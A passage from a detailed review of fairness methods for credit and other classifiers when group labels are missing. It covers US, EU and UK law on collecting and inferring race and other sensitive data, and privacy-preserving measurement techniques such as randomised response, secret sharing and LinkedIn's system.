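| Labels from another population | Group in one population, outcomes in at least one | Something stays the same in both populations | About 0.01 of AUC (PCCS); 1–4 points (FairDA) | The two populations differ in the wrong way |
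| Training without groups | Nothing for training; some groups for tuning and checking | People in the checking sample are typical of their group | 0–1 point (ARL); 3 (DRO, Adult); 8 (JTT, CelebA) | The hardest cases may be wrong labels or the wrong people |

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these experiments hide group labels at random, which is the easiest case. A few hide more labels in one group than in the other, and one hides the labels of the people with the fewest links in a network. None of the training experiments makes disclosure depend on the combination of group and decision. In our lender example, that pattern made a 20-point gap look like a 3-point gap. The robustness results are therefore probably too optimistic for data that people volunteer.

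Most studies also cover only two groups. FairDSR and the Georgetown study both do, so their results don't show how well a classifier would tell several small groups apart. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) is an exception. It divides Adult into three racial groups, of 85%, 10% and 5%, and tests the effect of flipping 20% of the training labels. It also repeats each experiment 100 times, whereas many rankings in this field are based on four to ten runs. Even so, with sex as the attribute, it could not determine which of two of its methods was fairer.

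Studies repeatedly use Adult and COMPAS, where the gaps are unusually large. On the newer census data that Kenfack and colleagues tested, the gap without fairness constraints was a third as large as on Adult. A method that removes most of a large gap has less room to reduce bias on the newer data, so its loss of accuracy may be harder to justify.

No published study appears to compare complete cases, imputation and the different forms of multi-task learning on the same data. Kenfack and colleagues did not train an outcome model on only the rows with a recorded sensitive attribute. Jung and colleagues did, but they did not include a multi-task method. Jiang and colleagues tested a multi-task model, but not CGL or complete cases. *FairPrep* (2019) compares deletion with two kinds of imputation on Adult, but the missing values are in occupation, type of employer and native country, not in the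 sensitive attribute.

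## What the law allows organisations to collect, infer and use

A lender can use the methods in this comparison only if the law lets it obtain and use the group labels those methods need. Asking applicants for their group, inferring it, using it in training and using it in a decision are different acts, and a law may ban one while permitting another. American credit law, which changed in 2026, mainly restricts asking for an applicant's group and using it in a decision. European data protection law, which also changed in 2026, restricts any handling of data on ethnicity, religion or health, whether the organisation asked for the information or inferred it.

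### Asking American borrowers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Age is not on this list, so a car lender may well know its applicants' ages but not their race.

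There is an exception for self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance with the Act. It must tell applicants that

- they don't have to answer
- the purpose is to monitor compliance with the Act
- federal law bars the lender from discriminating on the basis of the answer or a refusal to answer
- it will record some of the information from their appearance or surname if they don't answer (where this applies)

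Because answering is voluntary, the recorded rows from a self-test can misstate the gap, as with any other voluntary disclosure.

Regulation B encourages lenders to test themselves by making the results privileged, which limits their use against the lender. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* excludes from the privilege any data that the law requires a lender to collect. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* adds that if a test shows a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege.

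Jiang and colleagues cite the self-test exception when they argue that developers can often obtain a small number of group labels. The exception allows a lender to ask for this information to conduct a self-test, but it does not expressly permit the lender to train its next model on the answers. Applicants have also been told that the purpose is monitoring. The exception is therefore better suited to lenders that train without group labels and keep the few they have for checking than to lenders that train with a fairness term.

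### Mortgages and small businesses

Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when someone applies to buy or refinance their main home, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*. Applicants may decline to answer no matter how they apply, although Fortune's article suggested that those who apply in person or by phone must answer.

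If a mortgage applicant declines to give their ethnicity, race or sex in person or on a video call, the lender must record it, as far as possible, from their appearance or surname. An online application without video counts as a postal one, and the lender doesn't have to follow up if the applicant leaves these questions blank. Mortgage records can therefore mix applicants' own answers with loan officers' guesses. A developer who trains an attribute classifier on all these records treats the guesses as applicants' true groups, so it is safer to keep the two kinds of record apart.

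Similar data will become available for small businesses. Regulation B requires many lenders to collect the ethnicity, race and sex of a business's main owners, and a 2026 CFPB revision gives them until 1 January 2028 to comply.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Section 1002.5 bans asking about race but does not mention calculating it from information the lender already has. Regulators made such calculations themselves, for example when the CFPB and the Justice Department used BISG in their 2013 case against Ally Bank. Ally let car dealers add a mark-up to its interest rates, and the agencies estimated that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid higher mark-ups than white borrowers.

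Lenders objected that BISG misclassified borrowers and overstated the gaps between racial groups. The mortgage tests by Chen and colleagues only partly support them, because rounding BISG's probabilities to a single race overstated the gaps, but using the probabilities as weights understated them. In 2018, Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on discrimination in car loans but did not ban BISG.

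Errors about individuals matter more when a settlement pays compensation. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have an 80% probability of being Black, and the probabilities are well calibrated. Paying all of them would send money to about 200 people who aren't Black, while Black borrowers with low probabilities would get nothing. These errors would remain even if the estimated gap were exactly right.

A lender that uses BISG on its own records may also have less legal protection than one that asks applicants directly. Regulation B makes the results of a self-test privileged only if the test creates information the lender could not get from its existing loan files. An analysis of names and addresses in those files probably doesn't qualify.

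### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado came close to requiring tests that use inferred race. A 2021 state law covers insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit scores. The law firm Locke Lord (2023) describes a draft regulation that would require life insurers to test their underwriting decisions for racial discrimination, using BIFSG, a version of BISG that also uses first names, to infer race.

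The draft apparently never took effect. Colorado has waived the duty to describe such tests in annual reports until it adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver covers life, car and health insurers, who must still meet the regulation's other requirements.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a failed test. The American Academy of Actuaries criticised a Colorado proposal for relying on p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference. Suppose a large insurer accepts 60% of one group and 59% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each. The p-value is far below the usual limit of 0.05, so the insurer fails over a 1-point gap. A small insurer that accepts 60% and 52%, with 200 applicants in each group, has a p-value of about 0.11 and passes with an 8-point gap. Errors in inferring applicants'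 groups add to the problem.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Much of the legal pressure to measure gaps came from disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, a policy that applies the same rules to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately and has no adequate business justification. Our lender's 20-point gap in approval rates could lead a regulator to ask whether the model was justified, but it would not prove a violation.

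In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement. The CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B that November and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

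Regulation B now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's examiners no longer follow the parts of their procedures that deal with it, according to the agency's examination manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

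The change probably affects self-tests too. If an unequal effect alone no longer violates ECOA, a lender that finds one may not have to correct it to keep the results privileged. The lender would still have to take corrective action to keep that privilege if it found evidence that it had intended to discriminate.

The new rule also removes one way to collect group labels. Lenders can run special purpose credit programs for disadvantaged people and ask for otherwise restricted information to decide who is eligible, but they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the characteristic that participants share.

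The courts may still reverse these changes. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

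Disparate impact claims are still possible under American law. The Supreme Court recognised them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also enforce their own laws, and Massachusetts reached its settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025, after the executive order. A lender that stopped measuring disparities in its lending because federal agencies had lost interest would be taking a legal risk.

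### Special-category data in the European Union

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these special categories:

- race and ethnicity
- political views
- religion and philosophical convictions
- membership of a trade union
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone
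- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

Article 9 does not list sex or age, so a lender needs an ordinary legal basis to process them, but not an Article 9 exception.

The GDPR's ban on processing special-category data also applies when an organisation infers a person's missing group. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban, set out in Article 9, covers information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. In 2023, it added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A surname on a loan application is not automatically special-category data, but a lender that uses it to estimate ethnicity has probably created such data, even if many of the estimates are wrong.

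### The AI Act's exception for correcting bias

An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring and hiring models, to process special-category data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. The exception did not cover deployers, which use a system in their work.

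*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, a bank could use it to check a credit model it bought from another company.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. The right-hand column gives their likely consequences for a lender with missing group labels.

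| Condition | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The lender must consider alternatives before it collects or infers ethnicity |
| Technical limits on reuse, and strong security, including pseudonymisation | It cannot freely reuse the labels for other purposes |
| Strict and documented access controls | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality can see the labels |
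| No transfer to other parties or access by them | Borrowing another organisation's labels becomes very difficult |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It may need new labels to check its next model |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | It must explain why other data could not achieve the aim |

The first condition raises the question of whether a lender could train without group labels. Two methods that do so, DRO and adversarial reweighting, did not narrow the demographic parity gap on the Adult dataset, while training with true group labels nearly closed it. The lender could use such results to argue that methods without labels don't correct this kind of bias. But it would be harder to justify collecting everyone's ethnicity if a random sample were enough to estimate the gap.

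Checking a model regularly may conflict with the deletion rule. Bias can return when the applicants change, so a lender might want to keep the labels for later checks. The text does not define when a bias counts as corrected.

In January 2026, while the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked for a clearly limited exception and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text applies the same six conditions to everyone the exception covers. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that a separate proposal on data and privacy law was still going through the legislative process in July 2026. The GDPR may therefore change too.

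### A permission that comes before the duty

The Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. The new exception is in a chapter of the AI Act that already applied (since 2 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert), so organisations can rely on the exception now.

The duty to look for bias in high-risk systems starts later. The Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market by their start date must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

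For the organisations and systems that the Omnibus added, Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to detect or correct bias. A company with a low-risk model may collect ethnicity data under the six conditions, but the article does not require it to. However, EU equality law still applies and covers indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's special categories after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 includes an exception for monitoring equality. An organisation may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to review whether people receive equal opportunity or treatment. The exception does not cover processing for decisions about a particular person or processing likely to cause substantial damage or distress. People can tell the organisation in writing to stop using their data, which would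 create more missing labels.

Measuring a model's gap fits this exception well, but training fits it less clearly. The labels of past applicants would shape a model that decides on future applicants, though the lender would not use anyone's label to decide that person's own application.

Under the Equality Act 2010, treating someone worse because of their race is direct discrimination, and a good business reason is no defence. A neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. UK lenders therefore have a legal reason to measure the effects of their models.

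### Using groups in training or in decisions

Suppose one lender trains a model with a fairness term, and the finished model uses only income and credit history. Two applicants who match on both always get the same decision. Another lender approves applicants in group 1 who score above 0.6 and those in group 2 who score above 0.5, so an applicant who scores 0.55 gets the loan only if they belong to group 2.

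The second lender would break American credit law if the groups were defined by race or sex. The CFPB's manual states that lenders generally may not consider a prohibited characteristic when they evaluate applicants, and closing a gap between groups is not among the listed exceptions. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age directly, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Federal law also expressly bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

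Using a predicted group instead of the true one probably doesn't solve the problem, as Lipton and colleagues argue. A lender that switches between models by predicted race is deliberately using surname and address as proxies for race, so it would struggle to show that it didn't intend to treat the groups differently.

Legal scholars disagree more about training. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts may treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, which American law strictly limits. Pauline Kim responded to this line of argument in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that taking race into account while designing a model is not always discrimination, so some methods need no special justification. For example, removing a biased feature after comparing groups is easier to defend than adding points for members of one group.

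A fairness term lies between these cases. The finished model does not use race as an input, but the developer chose its weights partly for their effect on racial groups. Lenders could once defend this choice as a way to avoid disparate-impact liability under ECOA. The CFPB's new rule weakens that defence, so closing a gap between racial groups may now carry more legal risk.

The table applies these arguments to race or sex in American lending.

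| Method | Group information used in the decision | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Training without group labels | None | Fewest difficulties |
| Fairness term with recorded or inferred groups | None | Disputed |
| Linked models chosen by predicted group, or FairNet's detector | Predicted group | Doubtful, for the reasons Lipton and colleagues give |
| Different cut-offs, or linked models chosen by stated group | True group | Generally barred |

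European law also distinguishes between using sensitive data to train a model and using it to make decisions. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions based on special-category data, even where other processing of such data is lawful. Article 4a also fits training better than decisions, because a lender can delete the ethnicity labels once it has trained and checked the model. If the lender set a different cut-off for each ethnic group, it would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model.

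Sex is outside Article 9, but equality law still limits its use. In 2011, the Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of statistics. Insurers could still record their customers' sex but could no longer use it to set an individual's price.

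## Collecting group data: the arguments, and ways to limit exposure

A lender that is legally allowed to ask for race or religion still has to decide whether to ask. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who work on or close to algorithmic fairness, most at technology companies in the United States. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Most had data on age and gender, but few outside hiring, health care and parts of finance had data on race. Even so, Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that companies should simply collect more.

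### The case for collecting

An organisation cannot show or correct a disparity that it has not measured. One health-care team in the interviews had a model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. The team had a reason to investigate only because its data included language, and it found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis.

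Methods that avoid asking people for their group still depend on data from people who were asked. BISG uses census answers, an attribute classifier needs rows where the attribute is recorded, and models trained without group labels need some labels for checking. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* reports that LinkedIn used its members' own answers to test three versions of BISG. Leaving out addresses slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, which LinkedIn could not have learned from the estimates alone.

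Not collecting group data can also suit the organisation better than its customers. Interviewees described lawyers who weighed the benefit of testing for bias against the risk that the results would surface in a lawsuit. In lightly regulated industries, having no such data was often the safest course for the company.

### The case against

A list of people's race or religion can help someone detect discrimination, but it can also help someone discriminate, and nobody can undo a breach. A few interviewees doubted that their own companies would keep such data away from other uses. LinkedIn's researchers point out that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect, and that the risk grows as a company collects more data and keeps it longer.

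Choosing the categories is another problem. A product manager in hiring complained of having six boxes for race and two for gender. Until 2024, the American federal standard had no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent, and agencies have until March 2029 to adopt the revised version. Finer categories describe people more accurately but leave fewer people in each. Five attributes with four options each make 1,024 combinations, so our lender's 10,000 applicants would average about ten per combination. In Europe, the relevant categories also differ between countries and may include migration status, religion or Roma descent.

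Collecting the data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Some interviewees had to shelve work on groups that company policy did not cover. Andrus and colleagues also cite the debate over collecting racial data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Opponents argued that without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, the data would mainly support stories that blamed disadvantaged communities.

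Supporters of collection can answer some of these objections by attaching conditions to it. One outside consultant suggested that companies make public, enforceable promises to use the data only for fairness work. Another interviewee wanted companies to report the results back to the people who supplied the data. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation first decide its goals and who will have the power to act on the findings. These conditions make misuse less likely and action on the findings more likely, but they do not protect anyone from a data breach.

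### How willing people are to answer

Response rates are low where answering is optional. About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have answered its voluntary survey on race and ethnicity. An interviewee in finance called response rates to optional surveys there incredibly low. One social media company asked users about giving more demographic information, and they generally refused because they feared it would determine what they saw. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, though an incomplete profile may not be a refusal to state one's group.

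These figures show how few people answer, but not why, or whether the people most at risk of discrimination answer less often. Some people may never have seen the question, and others may not have found a category that fits. In the Atlanta health records, children with no recorded race lived in areas that were on average 25% Hispanic, compared with 10% for the other children. American forms have traditionally asked about race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, so some Hispanic families may have seen no suitable answer to the race question. The revised federal standard combines the two questions.

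People's trust may depend on what they get in return for their data. A health-care interviewee compared giving data to donating blood. Patients can see why a hospital might need to know their background, but loan applicants have more reason to suspect that their answers will count against them.

### Inferring the group without asking

Inferring applicants' groups gives the lender an estimate for nearly everyone and spares applicants an awkward question, but it also takes away their chance to refuse. One interviewee at a social media company would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent, and one in hiring was "deeply opposed" to inferring groups at all. Interviewees in American finance treated BISG as routine because their regulator had used it. A lawyer in the study said it was unclear under some privacy laws whether a company must show people what it has inferred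 about them.

Errors are also more common for some groups than others. In the Atlanta study, Li and colleagues found that the methods failed to identify most Hispanic children. When a method labelled a child's race as "Other", it was right at most one time in eight. Inference is therefore most likely to mislabel the people whom the standard categories serve worst. Li and colleagues treat imputed race as a proxy for use in analysis, not as a replacement for self-reported race.

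One reply is to estimate only totals, such as the share of applicants in each group, without labeling any individual. LinkedIn comes close to this with the design in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which rules out assigning anyone a single race and lets members opt out of the measurement. However, the system still calculates a probability for each member it includes, and members can opt out only if they know about the measurement.

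Inference can be the better choice when discrimination depends on how a person appears to others. If hosts on a rental site turn guests away because of their names or photographs, the relevant attribute is the race the hosts perceive, which may differ from the guest's own answer. This reason does not apply to a loan model that uses only income and credit history, because its decisions do not involve perceiving anyone's race.

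### Leaving the labels with someone else

Veale and Binns (2017) proposed that a third party whom people trust more than the company should collect the group labels. A lender could send its decisions to the third party, which would measure the gap between groups or help train a fair model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, designed four training methods in which the third party communicates with the developer without revealing anyone's group. These methods were fairer and more accurate than existing counterparts on three datasets. Hiding the labels should not by itself improve a model, so the gains probably came from other differences between the methods.

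*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), which Veale co-wrote, describes the weaknesses of this arrangement. People still have to reveal their group to somebody, hackers could attack the third party, and the company may have to hand over a model it considers a trade secret. Andrus and colleagues add that the third party would face the hard questions of which groups to compare and what to do about a gap. If the company then treats fairness as someone else's job, these questions may go unanswered.

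### Calculating with encrypted labels

Kilbertus and colleagues propose a system in which only the applicant can read the label. The applicant's browser splits the label z into two numbers that are meaningless on their own. It picks a random number r, then sends z − r to the lender and r to a regulator.

Suppose z is 1 for members of group 2 and 0 for everyone else, and all the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits.

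| Applicant | Label | Lender receives | Regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| B | 0 | 19 | 81 |
| C | 1 | 96 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 79 | 23 |

The lender's and regulator's totals add up to 102, whose last two digits are 02, so two of the three applicants belong to group 2, but neither side has learned which two. The real system uses much larger numbers and more elaborate protocols, which also allow multiplication and comparison.

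The lender and the regulator can use these shares to check a model, or to train one under a fairness constraint, without the regulator seeing the model. The regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved version. If a refused applicant complains, the two sides can check whether the approved model would have made the same decision, which would expose a lender that had switched models.

The secrecy depends on the lender and the regulator not combining their shares, and the published proof assumes that both follow the protocol. The lender could still infer applicants' groups from other features it sees. Encrypting those features too would roughly double the computation and prevent developers from exploring the data. Computation was already a constraint in 2018, when multiplying two ordinary decimal numbers under this kind of encryption took over 15 milliseconds, so a million in sequence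 would have taken more than four hours. Kilbertus and colleagues used a simpler number format to avoid this delay.

### What the result can reveal

Encryption hides the labels during the calculation, but the result can still reveal a person's group. Suppose the lender publishes a running count of approved applicants in group 2, and the count rises from 1,600 to 1,601 on a day when the lender approved only one person. Anyone who knows who was approved that day can tell that the person belongs to group 2.

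Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. In the version that protects only the group label, changing one person's group can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. When ε is 1.39, this factor is 4. Our lender could meet that standard by adding noise of about one person to each of two counts, the approved and the refused members of group 1. This would typically change the measured gap by only 0.03 points.

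Training is harder to protect because it uses the labels repeatedly. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) adapts two existing methods, including the adjustment by Hardt and colleagues, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's race. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) notes that a differentially private algorithm may not be able to be both exactly fair and useful. Roughly, this is because the algorithm must be able to produce the same models whatever the labels are, and a model that is exactly fair under every possible labelling must give everyone the same decision.

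### Small groups leak more

In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) examined whether fairness methods themselves expose people. They used membership inference attacks, which try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular person was in its training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested five fairness methods against three attacks on ten versions of mostly standard datasets, dividing people by group and outcome.

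The smallest subgroups were consistently the easiest to attack, with or without a fairness method. One person among 50 affects what a model learns about their group far more than one among 5,000, so it is easier to detect that their record was in the training data. No fairness method lowered the risk in every case. Exponentiated gradient reduced it most for random forests but did poorly with decision trees and neural networks. Calibrated equalized odds, which adjusts the finished model's predictions, brought the attacks' success close to that of guessing but shifted errors between subgroups unpredictably.

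Differential privacy also made most attacks little better than guessing, but the loss of model accuracy varied widely. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for random forests with no fairness method. MEPS is a survey of medical spending.

| Data (sensitive attribute) | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
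|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| COMPAS (race) | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| MEPS (race) | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |

The paper's text calls the subgroups in the last two columns privileged, but by its own definitions one of them belongs to the disadvantaged group. Accuracy fell for people with favourable outcomes in both groups. In the bank data, where most people have unfavourable outcomes, the noisy model probably defaulted to predicting the more common outcome. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that differential privacy can improve fairness scores while making the model less useful.

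The audit measured whether attackers could tell who was in the training data, not whether they could discover anyone's race, and everyone's group was known in training. The audit therefore does not show how much a model trained on a few hundred group labels would reveal about those people, though the result for small subgroups is a reason to check.

### Randomised answers

Applicants can also add the noise themselves, before anybody else sees their answer. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, use randomised response, a technique from survey research. Suppose each applicant's device has an 80% chance of reporting the true group and a 20% chance of reporting the other. Someone whose record says "group 2" has only a 73% chance of belonging to that group, and can deny belonging to it.

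If everyone answers, our lender gets the same figures as with the 80% proxy: 5,600 people recorded as group 1, 3,200 of them approved, and a measured gap of 11.7 points. But the lender now knows the error rate exactly, so it can recover the true counts:

true count = (recorded count − 0.2 × total) / 0.6

For group 1, this gives (5,600 − 2,000)/0.6 = 6,000 people. The lender approved 5,200 people in all, so the number of approved people in group 1 is (3,200 − 1,040)/0.6 = 3,600. That leaves 1,600 approved among the 4,000 people in group 2. The approval rates are 60% and 40%, which is again a gap of 20 points.

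Dividing by 0.6 also enlarges chance errors, which widens the margin of error. The last row of the table uses the earlier example in which half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 disclose.

| Group labels | Estimated gap (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for all 10,000 | 20 | ±2.0 |
| Randomised labels for all 10,000, uncorrected | 11.7 | ±2.0 |
| Randomised labels for all 10,000, corrected | 20 | ±3.4 |
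| True labels from 3,800 volunteers | 20 | ±3.8 |

The lender would need nearly three times as many applicants to restore a margin of 2 points. Still, noisy answers from everyone give a slightly more precise estimate than true answers from the volunteers, and they don't depend on the volunteers being typical of their group. The correction is more trustworthy than the same correction for an inferred group, because a random flip is unrelated to income, address or the lender's decision.

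This advantage depends on people trusting the protection. If a quarter of group 2 distrusted the system and always entered "group 1" before the flip, the corrected gap would be 17.1 points, assuming the lender approved them as often as the rest of their group. Asking repeatedly also weakens the protection. Three independent answers of "group 2" would raise the probability that a person belongs to group 2 to 98%, from 73% after one answer.

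The device must add more noise when there are more groups. With six groups and the same ε, it could report the true group only 44% of the time. The error limit that Mozannar and colleagues proved would be four times as wide, before allowing for the smaller size of each group, and a lender would need 16 times as many people to offset the wider limit.

Mozannar and colleagues also show how to train on randomised answers. They first train a model to narrow the gap between the recorded groups. Any remaining gap understates the true one, so a second step adjusts the decisions using rates corrected for the randomisation. This step uses each applicant's randomised label at decision time, which would raise the legal problems of using group membership in a lending decision.

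### How LinkedIn combines these methods

LinkedIn runs a system that combines inference, randomised answers and encryption to measure how its ranking models treat racial groups. It first considered weighting the 6% who had answered the survey to represent everyone else. The weighted estimates pointed in the right direction, but their size was hard to trust, and each model under test would have needed its own weights. The system that it adopted involves two teams:

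1. The responsible AI team estimates each member's group probabilities with BISG and adds the survey answers, after randomly changing 5.26% of them. It blurs probabilities above 82.5%, so that a survey answer does not stand out from an estimate.
2. Both teams encrypt the members' identities in a way that lets them match records without reading who the records belong to.
3. The product team encrypts the model's results. The responsible AI team multiplies these by the group probabilities and adds them up without decrypting them.
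4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group, and both teams delete the individual records.

The responsible AI team also disguises the totals. If 1,600 of 4,000 people were approved, the team might multiply both numbers by 7. The product team would then see 11,200 approvals among 28,000 people, but the approval rate would still be 40%.

In a test on artificial data, the encrypted calculation matched the known answers to within 0.0003. LinkedIn then measured two real systems and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because LinkedIn uses a demanding test that reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. Two groups with scores of 50 and 53.5, each with a standard error of 1, have overlapping 95% intervals even though they differ significantly. The intervals also do not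 account for errors in BISG, and these errors can make a gap look smaller than it is. For one system, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group, so the test could not detect differences among them.

LinkedIn's privacy protection also has limits. The noise in the survey answers is light, with ε at 4.5, so a recorded answer is 90 times more likely to be true than any particular alternative. LinkedIn adds the noise after members have answered, whereas in Mozannar and colleagues' method, people release only randomised answers. Both teams also work for LinkedIn, so the encryption guards against careless or curious employees but not against a decision by the company itself. By contrast, when Airbnb measured how often hosts accepted guests, it used outside organisations to estimate race and help with the calculation. An organisation that copies LinkedIn's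 system should expect a lot of work, since testing it took at least ten times the effort of a comparable single-team system.

### Choosing whom to ask

An organisation can also limit exposure by collecting fewer labels. A random sample is the natural choice for measuring a gap, but it may contain few of the people who matter most for training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations*, designed Active Penalization of Discrimination (APOD) to choose them one at a time. It starts with a small random set of labels and repeats these steps:

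1. Train an attribute classifier on the labels collected so far and use it to guess everyone else's group.
2. Train the outcome model on everyone, with a fairness term calculated on the people with known groups.
3. Find the combination of guessed group and true outcome for which the model does worst.
4. Within that combination, ask for the group of the person who least resembles anyone already labelled.

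The third step compares each group's rate of correct decisions with the average rate for the same outcome. Our lender approves 80% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 65% of those in group 2, so group 2 is 7.5 points below the average of the two rates. Among people who would default, it correctly refuses 80% of group 1 and 85% of group 2, so group 1 is 2.5 points below. The larger shortfall is group 2's, so APOD would next ask someone who seems to belong to group 2 and who repaid. If the three candidates were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 away from their nearest labelled neighbours, it would pick the one at 0.9.

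On five datasets, including Adult and CelebA, APOD used group labels for less than 3% of the training data. For our lender, 3% would be 300 people. APOD's balance of accuracy and fairness was comparable to that of group DRO, which used every label. With the same number of labels, choosing people at random gave almost the worst results of the methods tested. Using only the third or fourth step worked less well than using both.

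In these experiments, the group label was always available on request, but real applicants can refuse. APOD would also guess applicants' groups without asking, then direct its questions at those the model already serves worst. Because it deliberately picks unusual people, its labels are a poor basis for measuring the final gap. A lender that used APOD for training would need a separate random sample to measure the gap, and should include the people in that sample when counting how many it asks for their group.
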